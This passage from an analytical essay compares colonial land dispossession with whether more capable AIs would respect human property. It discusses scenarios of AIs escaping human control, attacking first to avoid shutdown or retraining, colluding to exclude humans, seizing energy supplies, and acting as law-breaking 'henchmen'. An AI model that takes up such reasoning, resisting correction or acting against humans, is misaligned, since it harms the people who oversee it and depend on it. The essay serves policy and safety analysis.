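London restrained settlers mainly when doing so cost little, when it did not badly want the land, and when it did not depend on those settlers for votes. The Free State's Boers, for example, were not even British subjects. Settlers who already had their own elected government were much harder to restrain. In November 1895, less than two weeks after Chamberlain's settlement with the three chiefs, Britain transferred the Tswana lands south of the Molopo River, now part of South Africa, to the self-governing Cape.

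New Zealand's settlers also had an elected government in 1863, but London still paid for most of the war against Māori. British troops invaded the Waikato, and the colony then confiscated more than a million acres there. Ministers in London urged moderation but did not stop the confiscations. The Cape, by contrast, had to fight its 1880 war on its own, and lost. A distant government may therefore protect a weaker population best by refusing to pay for the settlers' wars, whether or not it sympathises with that population.

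The Transvaal gives evidence both for and against the idea that distant governments protected weaker populations. Britain annexed it in 1877 and returned it to the Boers four years later. In *W. V. King to Frederick Chesson, 7 January 1885*, King, a former official there, recalled that Africans had "groaned" under the Boer government and were glad when Britain took over. King was asking a humanitarian society for help and had reason to stress the contrast. In 1879, however, a British army conquered the Pedi, whom the Boers had failed to defeat three years earlier. Central governments usually have larger armies than settlers do, so they are more dangerous when they attack.

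In the United States, the federal government itself took the Black Hills, broke up reservations and ended its recognition of some tribes. Unlike the government in London, it answered to voters who wanted the land, and supporting Georgia against the Cherokee helped Jackson politically. A central government protects weaker populations when it is independent of the people who want their land, and distance does not guarantee that independence.

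### The Māori seats

Votes give a people leverage of its own. In 1867 New Zealand's Parliament created four seats for Māori, at first for five years. Voting normally required property, and few Māori qualified because they owned most of their land in common. The new law gave the vote to all Māori men, twelve years before all European men had it. But Europeans had 72 seats, and with the same number of seats per person Māori would have had about fifteen.

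The four Māori members could be outvoted on any important issue, and Māori lost most of their remaining land over the next half-century. The seats became valuable when the main parties were closely matched. After the 1946 election Labour held 42 seats to its opponents' 38, and the four Māori seats supplied its entire majority.

Matiu Rata, who held one of the Māori seats, became minister of Māori affairs in 1972 and promoted the law that created the Waitangi Tribunal. Labour had needed the Māori seats for its majority in 1946, but by 1972 it had a comfortable majority without them, so his influence came from his place in the cabinet and from wider Māori protest. Since the 1990s the number of Māori seats has depended on how many people choose the Māori electoral roll, and there are now seven. Parliament needs a three-quarters vote or a referendum to change some parts of electoral law, such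 as the voting age, but an ordinary majority could abolish the Māori seats.

### Lawyers and casinos

American tribes had too few voters to decide most elections, but from the 1960s they had more access to lawyers. Federal anti-poverty programmes paid for legal aid on some reservations, and the Native American Rights Fund began work in 1970 with money from the Ford Foundation. Its lawyers helped the Passamaquoddy and Penobscot of Maine revive an old land claim. A law of 1790 had required federal approval for purchases of tribal land, and Massachusetts, which then governed Maine, had bought most of the two tribes' land without it.

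In 1975 a federal appeals court agreed that the law applied to these tribes. Their claim covered up to 12 million acres, more than half of Maine, and made it hard for towns there to borrow. In 1980 Congress settled the claim for $81.5 million. In return the tribes accepted much more state control than most other tribes face. The law had been in force for almost two centuries, but it gave the tribes little until somebody could afford to sue.

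Tribes later gained their own income from gambling. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not apply its gambling rules to bingo and card games on reservations, and Congress regulated tribal gambling the following year. Tribal gambling revenue reached about $43.9 billion in 2024, but fewer than half of the recognised tribes run such businesses, and a small number near large cities earn much of the money. Congress could change the rules by ordinary law.

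Some tribes spent part of this income on lobbying. In the early 2000s, Jack Abramoff and a partner charged several tribes tens of millions of dollars and secretly split much of the profit. Tribes that hired advocates still needed a way to check their work.

### Self-government and prosperity

In the late 1980s the sociologist Stephen Cornell and the economist Joseph Kalt began studying why some reservations prospered while others stayed very poor. They concluded that natural resources and education helped little unless a tribe made its own major decisions, through institutions its members accepted. Among 67 tribes they compared, unemployment was about five percentage points lower where courts were independent of tribal politicians.

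Cornell and Kalt's best-known comparison is of two tribes that adopted similar constitutions in the 1930s, each with a strong central government. The constitutions suited the White Mountain Apache, who were used to powerful individual leaders, but not the Oglala Lakota, whose bands had largely governed themselves. The Apache built successful timber and tourism businesses, while the Oglala remained among the poorest people in the country. Cornell and Kalt attribute the difference to "cultural match", the fit between a tribe's constitution and its political traditions. But a cultural explanation is easy to find after the fact when only two tribes are compared, and the Apache also had valuable forests.

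Casinos do not explain all the progress since self-government expanded. Kalt and Jonathan Taylor found that real income per person rose in the 1990s by about 36% on reservations with gambling and 21% on those without, compared with 11% nationally. Reservations started from very low incomes, however, and remained far behind the rest of the country.

Critics question whether good institutions made tribes prosperous or richer tribes found it easier to maintain independent courts. Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker (2008) studied a 1953 law that gave some states authority over lawsuits and crimes on reservations, mostly without asking the tribes. They found that incomes grew faster where state courts had this authority, perhaps because outside lenders trusted those courts more. But Valentina Dimitrova-Grajzl and colleagues (2014) found that the same law increased crime and lowered incomes. In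 Australia, the social policy scholar Martin Mowbray objected that governments could use Cornell and Kalt's work to blame poor communities for their poverty and avoid paying for services.

The evidence that self-government helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular form of it. Frye and Parker found that incomes were higher on reservations with more autonomy, although those reservations' results also varied more. A richer government can better defend its people's rights because it can pay for lawyers, surveyors and accountants who do not work for the stronger side.

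### Whether leverage came before better law

Weaker populations usually had leverage before institutions protected them. The Basotho won the Gun War before Britain gave them a separate administration, and the three chiefs toured Britain before Chamberlain protected their reserves. American tribes had activists and lawyers before Congress expanded tribal self-government in 1975, but most of their casino money came after the courts and Congress had allowed tribal gambling. In New Zealand, however, Parliament created the Māori seats when Māori had just lost a war, and the seats gave them leverage only decades later.

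A legal right can also outlast the bargaining power that won it, though often in a reduced form. Britain left its forts on American soil within two years of the Treaty of Canandaigua, and the Haudenosaunee lost most of their bargaining power. The United States still sends them cloth every year under that treaty. But in the 1960s its Kinzua Dam flooded about 10,000 acres of Seneca land, after the courts held that Congress had authorised the dam despite the treaty.

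## Whether self-interest would make more capable AIs respect human property

The United States could flood Seneca land in the 1960s because it faced almost no consequences for breaking its treaty with the Seneca. Humans still have more power over AI systems than the Seneca had over the United States, since people own the computers that AIs run on and can switch them off. If AIs become able to evade that control, whether they respect human property may depend on what they would lose by taking it.

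A stronger side that is sure to win without losses keeps its bargains only if breaking them would hurt it enough in other ways. Economists, lawyers and others have suggested several ways that taking human property could hurt AIs, even if they don't care about people: they might weaken a law that they need themselves, lose profitable trade with humans, make one another afraid of being robbed next, or ruin an economy they could have taxed.

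### Retirees under a shared law

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), thinks people should judge future robots as they would judge a country to retire in, where low prices, agreeable company and protection from theft matter more than whether the workers share their values. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, both sides can gain from trade, and they mainly need a law that settles disputes well enough to prevent predation or revolt. Later, humans will have few skills to sell and will live off what they own. Hanson expects them to do well if robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. The economy would be so rich that even a modest share of it would buy a comfortable life.

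*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that an AI which shared our values would be worth far more to us than one that merely traded with us. That is a good reason to aim for shared values, but it does not help if the attempt fails. A more serious problem, raised in a comment under Hanson's post, is that a single dominant AI would have no equals to keep the peace with and so no need for the law.

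The comparison with retirees also leaves out why workers tolerate them. Pensioners vote, and many of their children are among the workers. Most workers also expect to be old one day and to need the same protection, a reason AIs lack because they don't expect to become human.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026) considers what happens if AIs, unlike Hanson's robots, stay outside the legal system. Today an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals only partly match the company's, the company has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would take the company's side. A misaligned AI that can plan would foresee this and try to disable humans first, and humans would foresee that too.

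Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In each cell of their payoff table, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
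| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back, so they attack either way. Humans reason the same way, and each side ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if both held back. Threatening the AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

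A legal ban on deleting AIs could give them a reason to obey, but this solution is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack, in which humans exploit obedient AIs, yields 5,000, and the ban means humans must leave the AIs 1,500 and can keep 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting them than by leaving them alone. If the attack yields only 3,999, no division works, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. The commitment problem also returns, with humans as the side that cannot make a believable promise. Every concession costs them something, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would keep making it.

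Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small trades that make both sides richer, such as computing power for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a surprise attack. Because an attack would end the trade, both sides would then do better to keep trading.

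This calculation counts later gains at full value, though they are usually worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein think that discounting later gains would generally just mean more trades are needed, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking still yields more. Peace therefore requires frequent trade or patient traders. An economy with billions of contracts might easily meet that condition. Mutual attack would still be possible, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein also value AI rights as a signal that humans intend to trade.

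The argument depends on humans having something to sell. AIs might keep buying human labour even after they can do every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, because human labour doesn't use chips. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

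Evidence that trade promotes peace includes the lower religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading. But those groups were much more evenly matched than humans and advanced AIs would be. The deerskin trade in the American South-East is a closer comparison. In the eighteenth century the Choctaw and their neighbours sold British merchants huge numbers of skins, and both sides gained. Then deer became scarcer and cotton made the land more valuable. In 1805 the Choctaw ceded about four million acres to the United States, and most of the price went to a trading firm they owed money to.

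Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power. Humans can reliably control weaker AIs. A much stronger AI could defeat humanity while losing little and might need nothing from it, so granting it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." Between these extremes, war is risky and destructive enough that there are deals both sides would prefer to fighting, but the range of such deals narrows as the AIs' chance of winning rises, as it did for American tribes.

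AIs could also use their property to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that war with a moderately powerful AI is almost certain if it has no rights, so granting it rights would at worst delay the war. They admit that humans might have no chance of winning the delayed war. Their reply also depends on the payoff table. If AIs without rights would mostly have left humans alone, giving them property would add to their power without preventing a war. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum post that takes up the proposal, acknowledges that it looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

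### The fear of being next

Filan introduces Assadi as chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. Assadi tries to make the argument work even when human labour is worthless. He asks why the other 49 American states do not take everything in Alaska, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. If AIs owned property under the same law as humans, they would have the same reason to leave human property alone.

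Suppose an AI owns property worth 100, and its share from joining other AIs in stealing everything humans own would be worth 10. If joining raises its risk of later losing everything by more than about nine percentage points, it is better off refusing. If humans own most of the world and its share would be 900, the risk would have to rise by more than 90 points before refusing was better. On this argument, human property is in most danger early on, while humans still own a great deal.

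Relations between countries provide some support. Iraq seized Kuwait and its oil in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months, partly because many governments did not want conquest to become normal again. But Kuwait was a recognised state, so other states had reason to fear the precedent. An AI also cannot stop a theft just by refusing to take part. If enough others go ahead, an AI that refuses gives up its share and still bears the added risk.

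Assadi considers three arrangements that could replace general respect for property. A single AI might own everything, AIs with superhuman skill at coordination might protect only one another, or all AIs might recognise property only among themselves. The first arrangement would require one AI to pull far ahead very quickly. In the January 2026 version of his post, he put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, because it would have to happen without many new chips or much new outside data. Part of his case for gradual change was that AIs could not yet replace junior programmers or reliably book flights, evidence that has quickly become outdated.

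Assadi replies that AIs would still struggle to trust one another enough to coordinate. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and if two AIs built a "treaty bot" together to enforce an agreement, one of them might secretly plant a weakness in it. He thinks a rule that protects only AIs would be most tempting if humans kept AIs as slaves, because all AIs would then have a common enemy. If AIs had property rights, their interests would differ, and some would share interests with humans. Companies would also have to train AIs willing to repay their training costs out of their wages, which would reward work on alignment.

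### Theft, taxes and credit

Thompson assumes that an AI does not care about human welfare and will steal whenever it would benefit from stealing. In his example, the AI wants zinc, which humans own, and he makes the humans' position worse step by step.

At first humans can still punish theft, but they will do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it. If they would lose 15 by letting the AI keep the zinc and 5 by recovering it and punishing the AI, their threat is believable, and the AI trades as long as the punishment would be worse for it than paying. If they would lose 25 by punishing the AI, they put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

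Next, the AI is too strong to punish, but humans can move some of their production to a rival AI that takes less. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets each year afterwards, and T what it could get every year by taking only a part. Let δ (delta) be the value it puts on next year's income as a fraction of this year's. It takes only a part when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

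If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 30, the AI restrains itself when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson then removes the rivals and gets the same inequality for a different reason. Humans who have lost everything produce little zinc, so a monopolist still does better by taxing them. He expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and need not die.

The worst case for humans is an AI that has only one chance to deal with them and no interest in their future. Humans can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 40, the AI will pay in advance for zinc that humans have not yet produced, as long as it values later delivery at 80% or more of immediate delivery. Thompson takes the idea from a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

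He concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans cannot punish the AI, that they have no rival to flee to, and that the AI is impatient. But his inequality also assumes that T is larger than s, meaning that the AI earns more by taxing humans than by taking over their land and working it. If the AI can run the mine itself, s might be 40, and the condition becomes 60δ ≥ 70. No δ below 1 can satisfy this, so patience no longer helps. Spain had reason to leave many Indigenous farmers on their fields because it lived partly off their tribute, whereas Georgia's settlers wanted the fields for themselves.

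Thompson replies, much as Salib and Goldstein do, that an AI might have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. He adds that even if an AI needs nothing from humans, they might pay it to limit the damage it causes, though only if they had something it wanted. Even an AI that enslaved people, he suggests, would give them food and medical care to protect their output. Sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean had the same incentive, yet for most of the century deaths among enslaved people exceeded births, and planters bought replacements from Africa. Self-interest protects workers poorly when replacing them is cheap, and an AI might be able to build replacements for human workers.

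### Whether AIs would include humans in their rules

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not alarm his neighbours, because they know he treats hens and people differently. AIs might also have ways of trusting one another that humans could not share. They could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could check their honesty, or build a third AI to represent them jointly, but humans could not tell whether such a design would cheat them.

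Unlike a farmer, who does not get his land from his hens, the first AIs to own property would probably get it from humans, so their titles would depend on human ownership. A similar dependence helped Māori gain recognition of their title but did less to help them keep their land. In the United States, courts protected settlers' titles by limiting what tribes could own.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the humans living there would take over, though they do not claim to know how or when. Assadi more hopefully compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach, whom Amazon does not rob despite being vastly better organised. But both are subject to courts and police that Amazon does not control, and the man can vote, whereas the mice have no such protections. Humans would be closer to the ice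 cream seller while they still ran the courts and the army, but closer to the mice once AIs ran them.

*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the idea that shares in AI companies could one day be worth whole galaxies. It argues that property always rests on somebody's power to defend it, and that AIs might protect one another's property through agreements that exclude humans. Even an AI that respected the law could persuade people to sign everything away. One of the post's examples is Aztec gold, which Spain took. But Tlaxcala, whose warriors had fought beside Cortés, kept its own government and some tax privileges under Spanish rule.

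One reply in the discussion points out that animals can respect ownership without any state. In a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith, two animals compete for a prize. Suppose winning the prize adds 60 points and an injury subtracts 100. If the animals always fight, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so its expected score is 30 − 50 = −20. Both do better if whichever arrived first keeps the prize. The rule holds because either animal can hurt the other. An AI that could take the prize from a human without risk would gain 60 points by ignoring the rule. The model is therefore a reason to think AIs would respect one another's property, but it gives little reason to think they would respect human property.

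Another reply relies on obedience rather than self-interest. If AI companies succeed in training AIs to follow a written specification that includes national law, the existing property system could survive because nobody has time to replace it. This would protect humans only if the training worked, whereas the self-interest arguments are meant for cases where it fails. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the opposite possibility, that well-meaning AIs might equalise wealth among humans, but doubts that companies would let AIs follow their own moral judgement. *Dos Capital* notes that private property is not certain to last even under normal conditions, and that the essay it criticises itself proposes heavy taxes on wealth.

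### Whether Cherokee removal was irrational

Assadi needs to explain why the United States expropriated so many peoples if expropriation harms the side that does it. He argues that Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee and other tribes was a mistake even from the American point of view. In his account, Thomas Jefferson had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need less land, and the policy was working. Jackson abandoned it out of racism and because the government could not keep settlers out. Other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

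Jackson's break with Jefferson was smaller than this implies. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia to obtain the Indian land within the state's borders as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. The following year, Jefferson wrote to the governor of Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Indians fall into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. He expected the tribes either to become citizens or to move beyond the Mississippi. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace, in *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999), regards Jefferson as an architect of removal. The Cherokee adopted the farming he recommended, but this gave them a stronger reason to refuse to sell their land.

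Assadi is partly right that the federal government struggled to control settlers. President John Quincy Adams threatened to use troops to keep Georgia's surveyors off Creek land, and the governor prepared the state militia to resist. But Jackson withdrew the soldiers already in the Cherokee goldfields, so lack of power was not his main problem.

Assadi's claim about the costs has more support. The historian Claudio Saunt, in *Unworthy Republic* (2020), estimates that the federal government spent about $75 million on expelling Native peoples in the 1830s and earned only slightly more by selling their land. Much of the money went on a seven-year war against the Seminole in Florida, in which about 1,500 American soldiers died. There is less evidence that the expulsions damaged American credibility. Plains nations kept signing treaties with the United States until the late 1860s, and the growth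 of the army and the settler population could explain the later wars as well as lost credibility could.

Even if removal was a bad deal for the country, the people who wanted it profited greatly. Georgia distributed Cherokee farms and gold lots by lottery for a small fee, and planters and speculators got excellent cotton land while the Treasury paid for the soldiers. Many people who did not expect to gain from removal opposed it, and the Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97. This weakens Assadi's argument, because a few well-placed AIs could also gain from robbing humans even if AIs as a group lost.

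Removal also did not make white Americans fear for their own property. Federal land sales reached a record of about 20 million acres in 1836, in the middle of the expulsions. Buyers evidently did not expect the government to treat them as it had treated the Cherokee. They could rely on the law's existing distinction between races, and the difference between AIs and humans would be at least as easy to see.

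### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which a stronger side took everything and gained by it. He says that the Tasmanians had lost most of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, that they had no authorities the British could negotiate with, and that the survivors of a short war "gradually died out". The colonists did take the whole island, but much of the rest of his account is wrong.

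Assadi's comparison of the Tasmanians to people of half a million years ago is misleading. The Tasmanians were modern humans who managed grassland with fire, built canoes and lived in distinct nations with their own territories. They were also capable fighters, who killed more than 200 colonists in the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent a line of about 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive them out, and the men captured two people.

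Negotiation did more to end the war. Arthur employed George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, who travelled with Aboriginal guides and spoke with the remaining groups. At the end of 1831 he won over the leaders of the two nations that had fought hardest. They agreed to stop fighting and walked into Hobart to meet the governor. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they made an agreement, which included a promise about their return. The British instead kept them on Flinders Island, in the strait to the north. In 1846 eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners and had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur. Arthur came to think that Britain should have made a treaty when it first settled the island.

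About 200 people went to the settlement on Flinders Island, and only 47 were alive when the government closed it in 1847. Most died of influenza, pneumonia, tuberculosis and similar diseases in poor housing.

Tasmanian Aboriginal people survived, though officials and newspapers treated Truganini, who died in 1876, as the last of them. Other Aboriginal women had raised families with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, and Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born in the Flinders Island settlement, had eleven children and lived until 1905. In the 2021 census about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

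These corrections make the case less reassuring for humans. The Tasmanians had leaders, fought well, negotiated and apparently reached an agreement with the British, but they still lost the whole island. Being able to talk to AIs might therefore not get people better treatment.

### Whether partial expropriation is reassuring

Assadi is right that total expropriation has been rare. Britain did not confiscate all property in India, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But Britain governed India largely for its taxes, trade and soldiers, which all required Indians to keep working. Where the stronger side mainly wanted land, as in most of the United States and Australia, it usually took nearly all of it. The milder cases are therefore weak evidence about the future Assadi's argument is meant to cover, in which human labour is worthless.

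Humans would not need a large share of wealth to live like Hanson's comfortable retirees, because a small share could still be worth a lot. The tribes in the study by Farrell and colleagues lost about 94% of their land. If AIs took the same proportion of human wealth, and the rest grew a hundredfold with the economy, humans would be six times as rich as before.

Average wealth would not matter much, however, if AIs bid up the price of energy or farmland beyond what people could pay. American tribes mostly kept land that settlers did not want, and AIs might find a use for nearly everything. Forcing people off their land can also be deadly, as it was for perhaps a fifth of the Cherokee. Each loss can make the next one easier. The tribes could no longer fight for their remaining land when allotment took most of it.

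## Which protections could carry over to humans living with more capable AI

Humans write the laws that apply to AI, own nearly everything, and train the systems that may become stronger than they are. The peoples who lost land to settlers had not written the settlers' laws or shaped their characters. New diseases also killed many people in the historical cases. AI doesn't carry diseases, though someone could use it to design one.

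Training gives humans less control over AI than it seems to. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. It also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will work on more capable systems (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

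Several other differences favour the AIs. Settlers took about eighteen years after the Treaty of Waitangi to outnumber Māori, and AI could overtake humans faster. A company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computers it runs on, while a human expert takes decades to raise and educate. Colonists often needed the labour of the people they ruled, but AIs may not need human workers. Colonists also needed the same clean water as those people, sometimes married them, and could imagine being robbed themselves. AIs could ruin farmland without going hungry. They learn from human writing, which contains much moral argument, but nobody knows how far they would act on it against their own interests.

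### Settling property in advance

Private titles in Hawaii survived annexation by the United States because the new government did not object to them. Humans start in a similar position, since nearly every mine, building and computer chip already has a legal owner.

Matthew Barnett, who proposes legal freedoms for AIs in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, thinks the law could keep protecting humans after AIs collectively surpass them. He points out that any individual today is far weaker than everyone else combined, yet does not live in constant fear of robbery, because society upholds laws against it. Humans could live off their property under such laws, much like Hanson's retirees. A critic asked in reply whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison is also weak because the people who could rob an individual need the same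 law themselves, whereas American settlers could take tribal land without weakening their own titles.

Secure property rights would not preserve humans' share of wealth either. Suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and earn 10% a year on it, while AIs own 1% and earn 30%. If both reinvest all their income, the AIs will own half in about 28 years. Humans will also be about fourteen times as rich by then, so Barnett reasonably calls this a peaceful loss of influence. He compares it to the decline of Europe's landowners during industrialisation, many of whom stayed rich by investing in industry. But Russia's landowners, who had stayed wealthy after losing much of their usefulness, lost their estates in 1917.

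Legal title protects only what somebody already owns. The law treats the resources of space much as Britain treated Australia, as belonging to nobody. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but governments disagree about whether companies may keep what they mine. The dispute over the Fosen wind farms suggests that arranging for every person to have a share in such resources would be much easier before AIs have built on them.

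Humans would also need a minimum holding that they could earn income from but not sell, like Fijian clan land. The holding could be shares in AI companies, for example, and people could spend the dividends. Congress similarly barred Alaska Natives from selling their shares in the new Native corporations for twenty years, and in 1987 it extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it.

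Even with a ban on sales, humans could lose their shares or the influence that comes with them. If humans own 100 of a company's 1,000 shares and it issues 9,000 more to other buyers, their portion of the votes falls from 10% to 1%. They lose no money if the new shares sell at a fair price, but they lose most of their influence. The rules would have to limit new shares, and also the taxes and seizure for debt through which many American Indians lost their plots.

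A guaranteed income might not be enough. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials while the economy booms. For example, a household with an income of 100 can afford ten units of energy at 4 each. If demand from AIs raises the price to 15, those units cost 150, which the household cannot afford even if its income rises by 40% to 140. A right to the energy itself, or to enough farmland, would avoid this problem.

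A guaranteed minimum is more secure as property that people hold themselves than as a yearly government payment, because property is harder to take away. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on government payments rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The Lakota were in this position in 1876, when Congress stopped their rations to make them give up the Black Hills.

### Agreements, courts and law-following AI

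Tribes usually knew when somebody broke a treaty, because they could see the miners or the fish wheels, but they struggled to get a remedy. People dealing with a more capable AI might not notice a breach at all. An agreement about things they can count, such as hectares left alone or electricity delivered, would protect them better than a general promise to respect human interests. The Boldt decision was easier to enforce because both sides could count salmon. However, much of what people value is hard to count.

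American courts read unclear terms in treaties with tribes in the tribes' favour. This rule would be easy to copy for contracts that an AI drafts with a person, where courts could read unclear terms in the person's favour. It would not help someone who agreed to a clear term without foreseeing its effects.

Enforcement depends on judges and officers who do not answer to the party they restrain. This is still true for now because humans staff the courts, police and armies. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate much of this work because AI will be cheaper and faster. Human soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the public has to worry about how soldiers with families among that public will react. Automated forces would remove both restraints.

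In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose putting legal duties on AI agents themselves, without necessarily giving them rights. They have in mind agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. A loyal agent might be an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects its owner to gain overall. If a crime would gain its owner 100 and carries a 10% chance of a 500 fine, the henchman commits it because the expected fine is only 50. A law-following agent would refuse even if it were certain to escape punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues propose legal duties because they expect some customers to want henchmen.

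Older schemes tried to translate a few laws into computer code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, which makes it more realistic to ask them to follow the law in general. A proposal to require this would start with central parts of criminal, constitutional and injury law, not every minor regulation. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) bases the proposal on the ordinary law of agency, which already assumes that people acting for others must obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest in government, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. Anyone who wanted to use an AI agent there would first have to show that it follows the law, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call essential in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025).

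Law-following AI could prevent illegal takings, but tribes lost most of their land under laws and treaties that American courts upheld. A law-following army would probably have kept miners out of the Black Hills while the treaty of 1868 protected the area. It would also have removed the Cherokee in 1838, because the Senate had ratified a treaty requiring them to leave, and it would have carried out allotment without objecting.

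The law itself also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when one person does it can be harmful when AIs do it at great speed and scale. For example, large numbers of agents could learn to get round rules against market manipulation. Many offences also require intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal system will adapt to superintelligence on its own. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on such problems, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). But if the AI Security Institute is right about current methods, nobody can yet provide the proof that O'Keefe and colleagues want before deployment.

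### Trustees and ants

The White Mountain Apache could check their trustee's work because their engineers understood buildings as well as the government did. Humans with an AI trustee might have nobody who understood its work. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem by supposing that ants had somehow got humans to serve them, largely through imaginary memoirs by these humans.

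In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater that threatens a colony, so they breed anteaters on huge farms, release them next to the ants and usually spear them before they do any harm. The ants would be better off without this, but they cannot object because they don't know what a farm is. In another memoir, humans may act only in ways that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans may lead infected ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

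A third group of humans can do more, and has to guess what the ants would want if they understood the world as humans do. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster.

A trustee with narrow duties may fulfil them in a harmful way, as the anteater farmers did. Limiting a trustee to actions the beneficiary understands makes it safer but much less useful. If the trustee is allowed to act on its own view of what the beneficiary would want, it becomes a guardian, and officials under the Burke Act showed how badly guardians can judge other people's interests.

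Conitzer describes an AI that is as far above humans as humans are above ants, but accepts that many researchers have a less extreme system in mind. If the gap is smaller, people with enough time and help could still judge many of the AI's decisions. Money is also easier to check than welfare in general. Without understanding the investments, pensioners can see whether a payment has arrived and an independent bank can confirm that the pension fund's assets exist, though neither can tell what a more loyal manager would have earned.

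Another AI might be able to estimate that. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, and such a delegate could inspect the trustee's work. But it would need to be independent of the trustee, so the beneficiaries should choose and pay for it, and it should preferably come from a different developer than the trustee. The Special Trustee for Indian accounts lacked that independence.

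### Audits and promises in late 2026

Illinois has gone furthest among American states in requiring outside checks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an act signed in July that will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the act's requirements for its safety framework. The audits will help show whether a company does what it has promised, but not necessarily whether its promises are adequate.

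The company also hires the auditor itself. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A member of the public who suspected a breach therefore could not sue under it.

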